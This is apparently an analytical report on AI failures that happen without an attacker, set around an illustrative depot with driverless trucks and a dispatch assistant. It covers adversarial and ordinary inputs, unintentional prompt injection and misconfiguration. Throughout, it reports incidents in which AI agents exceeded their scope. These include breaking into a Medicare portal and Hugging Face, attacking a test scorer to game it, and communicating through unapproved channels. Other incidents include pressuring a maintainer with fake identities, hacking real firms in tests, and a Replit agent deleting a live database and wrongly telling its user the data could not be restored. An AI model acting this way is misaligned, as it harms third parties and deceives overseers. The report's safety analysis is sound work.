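The list was meant to give engineers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary, and the researchers revised it after trying it with Microsoft teams and 23 outside partners. It covers unfamiliar inputs, changing conditions and reward hacking, but has no entry for a language model's false statements. The closest entry for an agent that exceeds its scope is "side effects", which the list defines only for systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward).

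The list brought the two groups into one document but did little to connect them. For each attack, it records what the attacker compromises, how much the attacker must know and whether the attack breaks access rules. It has no equivalent fields for the unintentional failures. A noisy image and a deliberately altered one can cause the same misclassification, yet the summary tables do not link them. Siva Kumar and colleagues report engineering results that are mostly about security, such as a threat model for everyone at Microsoft who builds machine-learning systems and a standard process for classifying vulnerabilities.

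Later work has adopted or changed the division. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites the list and also separates intentional from unintentional failures. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 700 risks, instead treats intent as one property of a risk, alongside who caused it and when. Trend Micro's *Rogue AI* argues that security catalogues lack this information, because accidental risk often comes from a weakness rather than an ATLAS technique.

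### Agents outside their scope in 2026

Three well-documented cases of agents exceeding their scope come from tests of advanced models in June and July 2026.

In the first, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend".

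Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and that the company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the Medicare breach to 18 June. OpenAI emailed the government about it 84 days later, on 10 September. Government systems had not detected the breach, and an OpenAI executive accepted that it might have gone undiscovered without the email.

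The second case, in July, involved far more agents. During internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. On 26 August, after six days of work at OpenAI's premises, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents had shared messages through a channel OpenAI had not approved, and 700 joined the attack, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could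 trick it or tamper with it.

OpenAI identified four contributing patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data, but OpenAI says this did not improve their test scores. The figures of 1,200 and 700 cover only 7–13 July, the period OpenAI set for the investigation. Unauthorised communication had begun in May, and the break-in at OpenAI continued after 13 July.

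The third case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

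The two Sol actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 acted outside its scope in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. This figure cannot be used as a failure rate because the runs were not independent. Agents used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind, and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort. AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the agents' persistence on a hard task and partly to its own choices, including open internet access and faulty task instructions in some runs. Some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

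AISI also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and the Medicare agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so none of the cases shows how often a commercial agent would do such things. The Medicare case is the most relevant to the depot's dispatch assistant, because the agent was doing ordinary research and nobody had asked it to look for security flaws.

### Adversary, malfunction or both

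No person directed the intrusion, but Hugging Face still had to find the intruders, remove them and replace stolen credentials, as it would after a criminal attack. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Ignorance doesn't fully explain the intrusion, though, because the agents' recorded reasoning includes a remark that the attack was "arguably unauthorized".

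When an agent like this breaks into another organisation, the victim is dealing with an adversary, even though the organisation running the agent sees a malfunction. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion, describing a failure of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, calls such events "SI control incidents". It defines them as incidents in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the US administration's term for AI.) The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, and one event can be both.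 The document's examples of control incidents include unauthorised payments and unauthorised control of physical equipment.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If the depot's dispatch assistant opened a barrier because of an instruction hidden in a delivery message, the agencies would not treat this mainly as a control incident. They might if it opened the barrier because that was the quickest way to finish a job. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, criticises the definition for leaving out agents that an attacker has hijacked. In the Hugging Face case, some agents acted on goals they took from other agents, so the group as a whole was uninstructed, but it is less clear whether each agent was.

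There are good reasons to include such behaviour in threat catalogues. Hugging Face could have used the same logs and defences whether or not a person was behind the intrusion, and a red team can act out an agent's steps as easily as a criminal's. Catalogues also reach people who would not read a report on model training. The Medicare portal's operators, for example, needed to know that an agent might break in, whatever the reason.

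On the other hand, these failures have different causes and remedies from attacks. Jacob Krell, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, points out that when a model uses access it should not have reached, there is no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct, which an ordinary attack report would not cover. The likelihood of misconduct depends on the task, the training and the agent's permissions rather than an attacker's motives. If ATLAS included agents that break into systems, readers might also wrongly assume that it covered snow and slow degradation.

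The objections apply mainly to recording the causes in a threat catalogue, so MITRE could still add the agents' actions to ATLAS. These entries could carry a new label to show that no adversary directed the actions, since the current labels, Incident and Exercise, do not show this. A separate catalogue of failures could cover causes such as reward hacking, and the two catalogues could link to each other.

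In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced Internal Report 8621, which summarises a May workshop with more than 400 participants. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide, SP 800-61, with a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The road map, which has no deadlines, also includes a separate document on highly capable agents that act outside their scope in training and tests, the same subject as the October practices.

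NIST draws this boundary differently from Microsoft. Raunak and Cihon's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management* (2026), separate incidents in which the AI is attacked (Part A) from those in which its use or failure causes harm (Part B). Part B includes hallucinations and reward hacking, but also criminals' use of a working model to plan an attack, so an incident can belong there even if someone malicious caused it. An engineer who used only Part A would miss both misuse and malfunction.

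People at the depot may not know at first which part applies. The log entry for an opened barrier looks the same whether a hidden instruction or the assistant's own choice of steps caused it. Rerunning the job may not show the cause, because AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, as ExecutiveGov reports from the workshop. The operator should therefore store the messages, outputs and tool use for every job as it runs, and should respond to an incident first by withdrawing the assistant's access.

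### Deleting the attacker

An engineer can use a threat catalogue to find many unaided failures by removing the attacker from each entry:

1. Write down the wrong output or action that the attack would produce, without the attacker's method.
2. Ask whether the same output could occur anyway, and under what conditions.
3. Estimate how often those conditions arise, using weather records, logs or tests instead of an attacker's motives.
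4. Check which safeguards still work. A gate guard may stop an intruder but not a snowstorm.
5. For each model, go through the five kinds of failure and list any that no catalogue entry led to.

For the five ATLAS entries that apply most plainly to the depot, the first two steps might give these results.

| ATLAS entry | A similar failure without an attacker |
|---|---|
| Evade AI Model | Snow hides a worker from the detector |
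| Poison Training Data | A contractor honestly overlooks people in dim footage, and the detector learns to miss them |
| Manipulate AI Model | Routine retraining improves average accuracy but makes the detector worse at finding people who crouch |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise | The ready-made model has an accidental weakness because its developers had no winter images |
| LLM Prompt Injection | The assistant treats a haulier's remark about another depot as an instruction |

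Privacy failures can also happen without an attacker. *SoK: Machine Learning Governance* (2021) notes that a model can inadvertently memorise sensitive data such as credit card numbers, so it might reveal them in response to an innocent question. Some catalogue entries do need an attacker. Model extraction, for example, requires someone who wants a copy of the model.

The fifth step matters because the first four can find only failures that resemble attacks. Someone working from the table's entries would not naturally think of a miss rate that rises over 13 weeks, an assistant that marks trailers as delivered before they have been, or one that opens a haulier's booking system without being told to.

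### The detector in snow

Snowflakes reflect lidar pulses and add points close to the truck, while snow on a lens or in the air hides part of the image. If the operator retrains the detector in early December on footage from September to November, the detector may have had no training on snow since the previous winter, or ever.

Snow also leaves less time to detect a person. If it reduces the detector's range from 20 m to 12 m and the truck's braking from 3 m/s² to 1 m/s², the stopping distance at 15 km/h rises from 4.1 m to 9.9 m. The truck then travels only 2.1 m, or about five frames, before it must brake. The table compares this with the patterned jacket on dry ground, assuming that the detector misses a person in 60% of frames in snow and 90% of frames when the person wears the jacket. The figures are illustrative and assume that misses are independent between frames.

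| Condition | Stopping distance | Usable frames | Chance of no detection | Chance of never getting four detections in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacket, dry ground, 15 km/h | 4.1 m | 38 | 2% | 99.7% |
| Snow, 15 km/h | 9.9 m | 5 | 8% | 96% |
| Snow, 5 km/h | 1.4 m | 76 | Almost zero | 30% |

If a single detection is enough to trigger braking, snow is about four times as likely as the jacket to defeat the detector, although it hides the person in fewer frames. An engineer who compared only the rates of missed frames would wrongly rank the jacket as the greater hazard. Slowing to 5 km/h almost removes this risk, but under the tracker's four-detection rule the truck still fails to brake in time on 30% of approaches. The engineers would have to change that rule as well, which would make the truck brake more often for clumps of snow. If snow sticks to the lens, the same part of the view may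 stay hidden throughout the approach, and neither change would help much.

The separate lidar stop recommended as a defence against the jacket could react to snowflakes. The trucks would then stop repeatedly and flood the supervisor with restart requests, as an attacker might. Somebody might switch the lidar stop off to keep the yard moving, just when the detector is least reliable.

The depot therefore needs a rule for when to suspend driverless operation. At the start of each snowy shift, and every hour after that, an engineer could place a dummy at 12 m and suspend operation if any truck failed to detect it within a few frames. The operator should also keep the footage for the next retraining and reserve some of it to test whether the new version has improved.

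For the fifth step, the engineers would ask what else changes in snow. Ploughs may bury the walkways and clear the truck lanes, so people walk in the lanes. Even if the detector performed exactly as it did in autumn, there could be far more people in the trucks' path. No catalogue entry would lead an engineer to this hazard, but the yard staff who clear the snow could point it out.

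## Ordinary inputs that cause attack-like failures

Attackers who hide from a detector or hijack a language model exploit weaknesses that already exist, and ordinary inputs can trigger the same weaknesses by chance. A classifier can mislabel an unaltered scene, even in clear weather. An everyday object can match a pattern that a model has wrongly learned to treat as decisive. A language model can follow harmless text as if it were an instruction.

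### Photographs that fool classifiers

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 real photographs that image classifiers get wrong. They downloaded pictures of 200 kinds of animal and object from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, then ran ten crops of each through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. They discarded a picture if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the right answer more than 15% confidence. They then made a shortlist that limited how often the same confusion could appear, and chose clear pictures from it by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the filter, 1,452 made the shortlist and 80 entered the set.

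A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of ImageNet-A correctly. Classifiers usually get at least 90% on standard pictures of the same 200 classes, and the researchers estimated human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. DenseNet-121, which has a different design and was not used to filter the images, got around 2%, so the models shared many weaknesses. Some relied on the background, for example by associating snow with shovels.

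Larger models trained on far more data have since closed most of the gap. *MoE-ViE* (2026), a paper on image models, reports 93.2% for its largest model and 90.5% or more for two recent rivals. These models may have seen some of the pictures in training, because they came from public websites. The smallest version of the same model got only 68.0%, so the depot's engineers shouldn't assume that the problem has gone away if a truck's computer has room only for a small model.

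### Why the error rates are too high

ResNet-50's error rate of nearly 98% on ImageNet-A is a poor measure of how often it fails on ordinary photographs. The two models used as filters would have scored zero however good they were, because Hendrycks and colleagues removed every picture that either model got right. In the dragonfly figures, which give a better estimate, both models failed on every crop of about 11% of the downloaded photographs. That figure is still approximate, because some photographs may have been mislabelled and the strict filter removed others that a model would have got wrong from a single view.

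In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this selection effect on language tasks, using 18 models in turn as the filter. Filtering made the tests harder for nearly all models, especially those built from the same base model as the filter. It also changed which models ranked highest and kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators disagreed. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) applied a similar selection method to object detectors, so its images may have the same biases.

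The depot could easily make this mistake when it replaces its detector. Suppose the old and new versions each miss 100 of the same 10,000 labelled people, including 40 that both miss. (All depot figures in this section are illustrative.) On a test set made up of the old version's 100 misses, the old version finds nobody and the new one finds 60, although they are equally good overall. The engineers can use collected failures to find causes, but they need a random sample of footage to estimate a failure rate.

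### Everyday objects that act as triggers

A backdoor in a model is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants and sets off with a trigger, such as a sticker. Ordinary training can produce similar behaviour. Many training photographs of hummingbirds include a bird feeder, and *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) showed that classifiers label a feeder as a hummingbird even when there is no bird.

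Researchers split a classifier's score for each class into components and generated an image that strongly activated each component. A person then checked whether the image showed something other than the class. Checking all 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, took about 13 hours and yielded 322 misleading features in 233 classes. The researchers also collected real photographs that showed only the misleading feature, and several widely used classifiers made the same mistakes on them.

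Nearly everyone in the depot's training footage may be wearing a yellow vest. The detector could then mistake a vest on a hook for a person and stop trucks needlessly. It could also miss a visitor in a dark coat, which would be much worse.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 "natural backdoors" in 56 models that nobody had tampered with. One was a patch covering 0.9% of the image, which made a classifier give one particular wrong label to about 94% of 50,000 pictures. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews could reverse another model's classification of them as positive or negative in 90% of cases.

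Tao and colleagues found these triggers by searching for them, so the figure of 315 counts weaknesses rather than failures in use. The patch is a computed pattern that would almost never appear by accident, but anyone might write "tomatoes". An engineer therefore has to ask whether each trigger could appear at the site without an attacker.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that, without strong assumptions about the data, planted triggers are indistinguishable from features that were already there. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) found that ordinary objects can also set off a planted backdoor by accident. If a haulier's logo made a detector miss people, the operator would have to fix the detector whatever the cause, and find out separately who had access to the training footage.

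Such errors also occur on public roads. In July 2021, a driver filmed his Tesla's screen as the driver-assistance software mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. According to Gulf Today (2021), the car tried to slow down. Levin, in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon*, adds that billboards and Burger King signs had fooled other owners' cars. These are individual reports with no count of uneventful miles, so they can't give an error rate. Later software may also behave differently.

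### Harmless text that works as an instruction

If the depot's dispatch assistant obeyed a forwarded email's remark about another depot, that would be what *Agentic AI Security* (2025) calls unintentional prompt injection.

The closest measured case is coding agents following outdated instruction files, which they read before starting work on a project. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the file asked for one convention and the existing code used another, as happens when nobody updates the file. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

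This is a borderline case of injection, because the file is a legitimate source of instructions that no longer reflects what its owners want. The 90.1% figure applies only to projects designed to contain a conflict, and agents may follow such files less consistently in real projects. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 2,053 instructions with agents' code changes and found mean compliance of 59.8%, with many instructions either always or never followed.

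In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched GitHub for text that AI agents can see but human readers cannot. Among about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments, they found 2,281 pieces of hidden text directed at AI, of which only 43 were attacks. Most of the rest were notes that projects had left for their own agents. Hidden instructions that an agent encounters on these pages are therefore about 50 times as likely to come from a non-attacker as from an attacker. The study did not measure how often agents followed notes meant for other agents.

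Researchers have also searched for harmless wordings that lead to unsafe behaviour. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) reports that small changes to ordinary tasks made computer-use agents do things their users did not intend. Such a search can show that these wordings exist, but not how often people use them.

The depot can test its assistant with a method from *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024). Engineers put a harmless, unrelated instruction in the text the model is supposed to process and check whether the output shows that the model followed it. *ASIDE* (2025) used 9,160 pairs of tasks and texts for such a test. The depot's engineers could add "write the trailer number twice" to a few hundred old delivery messages and count how often the assistant complies.

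### Fourteen triggers a day

Each truck processes ten frames a second for eight hours a day, or 288,000 frames, and the fleet of 50 processes 14.4 million. A trigger that affects one frame in a million would occur about 14 times a day, or more than 5,000 times a year.

Those 14 frames are unlikely to be independent. The moon stayed in view of the Tesla, and Futurism's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Moon for Yellow Traffic Light* describes the car detecting one yellow light after another on an empty road. An error can also persist while the wrong label keeps changing. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers mislabelled images of the same swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

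As with the patterned jacket, the danger depends on how the bad frames cluster. If they come in runs of 50 frames, each lasting five seconds, the fleet would have one run every three or four days, and a single run could hide someone for an entire approach.

A trigger that hides people matters only when somebody is in the truck's path. If somebody is in the path in one frame in 1,000, and the trigger is no more common in those frames than in others, the two coincide in about five frames a year, or roughly one run of 50 frames every ten years. But if people wear the trigger, as with a new batch of reflective jackets, it appears whenever they do, and this estimate is far too low.

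Security analysts usually rate an attack's likelihood by the skill, equipment and access it requires, and sometimes by whether anyone has a motive. These factors don't affect how often the same failure happens by chance. A pattern that takes an expert weeks to compute would get a low rating, but if a haulier's new paintwork happened to have the same effect, its lorries would bring it into the yard every day. A published adversarial patch would get a high rating because anyone can print it, but it may never occur by chance. The engineers should therefore add a second estimate to each record, the expected number of chance occurrences per 1,000 hours of operation.

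### Searching the depot's logs

The engineers can estimate that number by identifying events in normal operation that resemble each catalogue entry on evasion, backdoors or injection, then searching the logs for the effects of those events.

| ATLAS entry | What resembles it in normal work | What to search for |
|---|---|---|
| Evade AI Model | Striped tarpaulins, reflective lorry sides, posters of people | Bumper-switch contacts after a "clear" label; repeated stops at one spot |
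| Poison Training Data, Manipulate AI Model | Objects that nearly always accompany people in the footage, such as yellow vests | A higher miss rate when the object is absent |
| LLM Prompt Injection | Forwarded emails, quoted orders, outdated standing instructions | Dispatch actions that no booking or operator request explains |

The last column lists effects because suspicious wording is a poor sign of an attack. When Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 typical injection phrases, 116 of the 123 candidates left after initial filtering were false alarms. Fifty-three of the false alarms were matches with ordinary English, such as "new instructions". *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) gives a similar example, a harmless question about a list of files that includes the line "Ignore large files and logs". Searching for unexplained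 actions avoids this problem and also finds injections with unusual wording.

After finding a possible cause, the engineers should remove it and rerun the input. They could delete the sentence from the message, or cover the logo and drive past a dummy. They should then count separate episodes instead of frames, and record how many hours of operation they searched.

When the detector misses a person, the error is hard to find because the detector's log contains no sign of it. Engineers need another record, such as lidar-triggered stops, bumper-switch activations or human labels on a random sample of video.

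The engineers also need enough footage. If frames were independent, three million checked frames without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate was below one in a million, and the fleet records that many in under two hours. If failures come in runs of 50, the engineers need 150 million frames, or more than ten days of footage. Checking that many frames by hand is unrealistic, so for very rare triggers they will have to rely on automatic cross-checks between sensors.

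### When robustness to attack helps with ordinary inputs

Developers usually make a classifier resist attack through adversarial training, which means training it on images altered to fool it, typically with only a very small change to each pixel. On ImageNet-A, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 1.68%, compared with 2.17% for the ordinary one. Both scores are too low for the difference to mean much, but the training didn't help. A strange angle or background changes an image far more than the alterations used in training.

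Adversarial training doesn't reliably remove triggers either. Neuhaus and colleagues found the false association with the bird feeder by examining an adversarially trained model, and ordinary models had learned it too. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training did little against backdoors, whose triggers can drastically change part of an image.

Adversarial training can still help with some ordinary tasks. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), it led to a 3–7% improvement in models' agreement with human judgements of which unaltered images looked alike. Increasing a model's size helps with a wider range of inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues report that larger networks did better on ImageNet-A, and that earlier research had found the same for images with small deliberate alterations and for those with common faults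 such as noise.

A defence against attack can cause accidental failures in language models. Developers train models to give instructions priority over text read through tools, so that a web page cannot take control of an agent. Xu and Wu think this training is why the agents followed an outdated file instead of the current code. They did not test models trained differently, but their remedy fits the explanation. When they added a sentence to the user's instructions giving existing code priority, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

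A defence against attacks therefore also helps with ordinary inputs when it corrects the underlying weakness or limits what a wrong output can do. It tends not to help when it only blocks the attacker's method. Removing hidden comments stopped all the GitHub attacks that Nakibly and Babo replayed, but it would not change a forwarded email.

Good results on ordinary inputs don't prove that a model can resist attack either. A model that gets 93.2% on ImageNet-A might still miss a pattern designed to fool it. The depot should test each new detector on a random sample of normal footage and, separately, on a dummy in the patterned jacket.

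## Misconfiguration and operating errors

A detector that passes both tests can still miss people if the trucks run it with the wrong settings. A flaw in a model lies in its weights, so it remains even when the rest of the system is set up correctly. In a misconfiguration, the model may be as good as its developers intended, but someone has, for example, given it the wrong permissions or set the truck to ignore its less confident detections. To tell the two apart, an engineer can rerun the input on a reference computer with the approved weights and settings. If the failure disappears, the cause is probably a setting or the truck's hardware, and retraining won't help.

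### Settings to check

The examples in the table are illustrative. Preprocessing is whatever the software does to an input before the model receives it. A monitor is a check that raises an alarm when a component malfunctions.

| Setting | Wrong value | Hazard | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Twelve trucks still load last quarter's weights | Trucks move towards people whom the old version misses | Version numbers differ in the start-up logs |
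| Decision threshold | 0.8 instead of 0.5 | Trucks move towards people whom the detector scored at 0.7 | Needless stops drop suddenly |
| Input preprocessing | Images at half the usual resolution | Trucks detect people too late to stop | First detections come at shorter distances |
| Permissions | The dispatch assistant can edit the yard map | Trucks drive across a walkway that the assistant has deleted | The access list includes rights that no task needs |
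| Network exposure | The fleet server accepts connections from the internet | An outsider can send trucks to occupied docks | A scan from outside the depot gets a reply |
| Logging | The trucks delete video after an hour | Trucks keep running with a fault that nobody can diagnose | Near-miss reports have no video |
| Monitors | The alarm for slow detection stays off after maintenance | A truck moves on the basis of old detections | A deliberate test fault sets off no alarm |

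Halving the resolution might save computing time, and it leaves the model unchanged. But a person 10 m away then covers only as many pixels as a person 20 m away did before, so the detector's range could drop from 20 m to 10 m. At 15 km/h the truck needs 4.1 m to stop, so the shorter range would reduce the number of usable frames from 38 to 14.

Most of these signs go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. The drop in needless stops is easier to notice, but it looks like an improvement.

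### An open database and a deleted one

In January 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz examined the internet-facing systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Within minutes Wiz found a database that anyone could query without a password. The database contained over a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys, and according to Wiz a visitor could have taken full control of it. DeepSeek promptly secured the database after Wiz reported it.

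Those chats were exposed because DeepSeek had logged them and left the log open, so nobody had to deceive a model to read them. An engineer who responds to every incident by logging more should also ask what the log would reveal to an outsider. Wiz concludes that the real dangers in AI often come from basic risks like this one. Wiz sells cloud security, so this conclusion serves its interests, but it also fits the finding by Grosse and colleagues that many AI security incidents stem from neglected security practice.

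In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database behind an app that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit was using one database for previews, testing and production, so an agent working on a trial change could destroy live data. The app was a demonstration, but the agent deleted real data and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it.

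Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, and a planning mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code. The agent's mistake caused a loss because development and production shared a database. A better model might delete the wrong data less often, but separate databases protect live data even when the model makes a mistake.

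### Hacking tests with an open internet connection

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used Irregular, an Israeli company, to test how well their models could hack. In a typical exercise, a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. In 2026 all four developers reported that models had reached real organisations during these tests, through internet access that should have been off.

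The most detailed account by a developer is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found six in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, using basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that this was untrue. The models also ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, so the breaches required both the deliberate omission of safeguards and the accidental internet access.

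Anthropic calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (a harness is the software that runs a model in a test). The operational failure, an open connection, explains how all three models got out, but not why they behaved differently. One continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, another reasoned its way back to believing that it was in a simulation, and the most recent one stopped.

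According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a model internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in a third-party service. OpenAI also attributes its case to a misconfigured test environment. Google said that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May and had stopped each time after identifying them as real. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google did not consider the behaviour misalignment, and that it saw no need to disclose the incidents publicly because they had not harmed the companies.

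Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that internet access was "unintentionally made available" and that the name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain. It describes all the disclosures as one underlying issue in a single test scenario, although Anthropic says that its three incidents involved three different scenarios. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". A hazard analyst needs to count the causes to know how many settings to correct, and the organisations breached to know how much damage one wrong setting can do.

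The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, but nobody noticed until Anthropic searched for them in late July. According to Irregular, such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Checking a setting directly is usually much easier than looking for its rare effects. An automatic attempt to reach an outside address before each test could have revealed the open connection on the first try.

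### Mistakes in ATLAS

ATLAS does include misconfigurations that someone has exploited. The exposed OpenClaw control panels are case study AML.CS0048, which PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution* reproduces with the label Exercise. The case describes what the researcher did in ten steps, from reconnaissance to running commands. Hundreds of owners had left a panel open, but ATLAS normally records such a mistake only when someone exploits it.

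An engineer can still learn about mistakes from MITRE's OpenClaw report by asking what happens if each mitigation is missing or set up wrongly. For "AI Agent Tool Permissions Configuration", the mistake could be granting the wrong permissions, and for "AI Telemetry Logging", it could be leaving logging off. The report also lists Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation and notes that OpenClaw needs no approval for destructive operations. Something close to this happened at Replit without an attacker.

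This method works well for permissions and logging, but it is unlikely to lead anyone to check the truck's detection threshold, which a well-meaning engineer could change.

### Checks that people skip under pressure

Catalogues also leave out the working conditions in which people make mistakes. Irregular says it usually has 48–72 hours to complete an evaluation, which can involve thousands of simulations. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed the incidents on human error and time pressure. He said the controls isolating the tests had not been set up as intended, and that the company had fixed the problem within a day.

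Irregular now plans to agree the setup of each test with its customers in writing and to recheck it before every run. The written agreement directly addresses the misunderstanding with Anthropic. The recheck adds work to a job that already has a tight deadline, so staff may well skip it unless it is automatic. Woodward also criticises the plans for lacking dates and named owners, without which an outsider can't verify the improvements.

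The depot could have the same problem with its morning check. If driving a truck towards a dummy takes two minutes, one engineer needs 100 minutes to test all 50 trucks. If work is running late, the engineer might test ten and tick the box for all 50. Nobody would notice, because most trucks would have passed. The operator could instead block each truck from starting work until its own log shows that it detected the dummy that morning, and at what distance.

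An account of a skipped check could help other operators, but it has no obvious place in a threat catalogue. The proposed SAFE scheme might provide a place for such accounts. Its draft principles include reviews of monitoring and human operations, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the scheme could also publish reference configurations.

### A record for each setting

For each setting, the depot's engineers can record the safe value, who or what can change it (including suppliers and automatic updates), what change would go unnoticed, and how the system behaves at the wrong value. To find out how it behaves, they should put the wrong value into a test truck and watch what it does, since a guess may miss effects on other components.

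The illustrative record for the detection threshold might look like this.

| Item | Detection threshold |
|---|---|
| Safe value | 0.5, as long as the tracker needs four detections in a row |
| Who can change it | The supplier, two software engineers, and anyone who knows the shared maintenance password |
| What change would go unnoticed | A rise, because it causes fewer stops and no error message; a fall to 0.3 would flood the supervisor with requests |
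| Behaviour at the wrong value | If the threshold is too high, the truck drives normally until it meets a person whom it registers late or not at all |

The operator also needs a history of each setting. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that a company may discover months later that it misconfigured a test, and must then work out which runs the error affected. It recommends recording what version ran, what configuration applied, who approved it and what changed. With such a history, the depot could list every truck and shift that used a wrong threshold.

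### Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8

The detector gives each possible person a score between 0 and 1, and the truck's software discards any score below the threshold. In this illustrative example, 120 of the supervisor's 200 stops per shift are needless, 50 are for people and 30 are for other obstructions. The yard manager complains about the false alarms, and a software engineer raises the threshold to 0.8.

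The table assumes dry ground, a speed of 15 km/h, 38 usable frames that are independent of each other, and a tracker that needs four detections in a row. A missed pedestrian is someone in the truck's path whom the tracker does not register in time for the truck to stop.

| Threshold | Frames in which the detector reports the person | Missed pedestrians per 10,000 approaches | Needless stops per shift |
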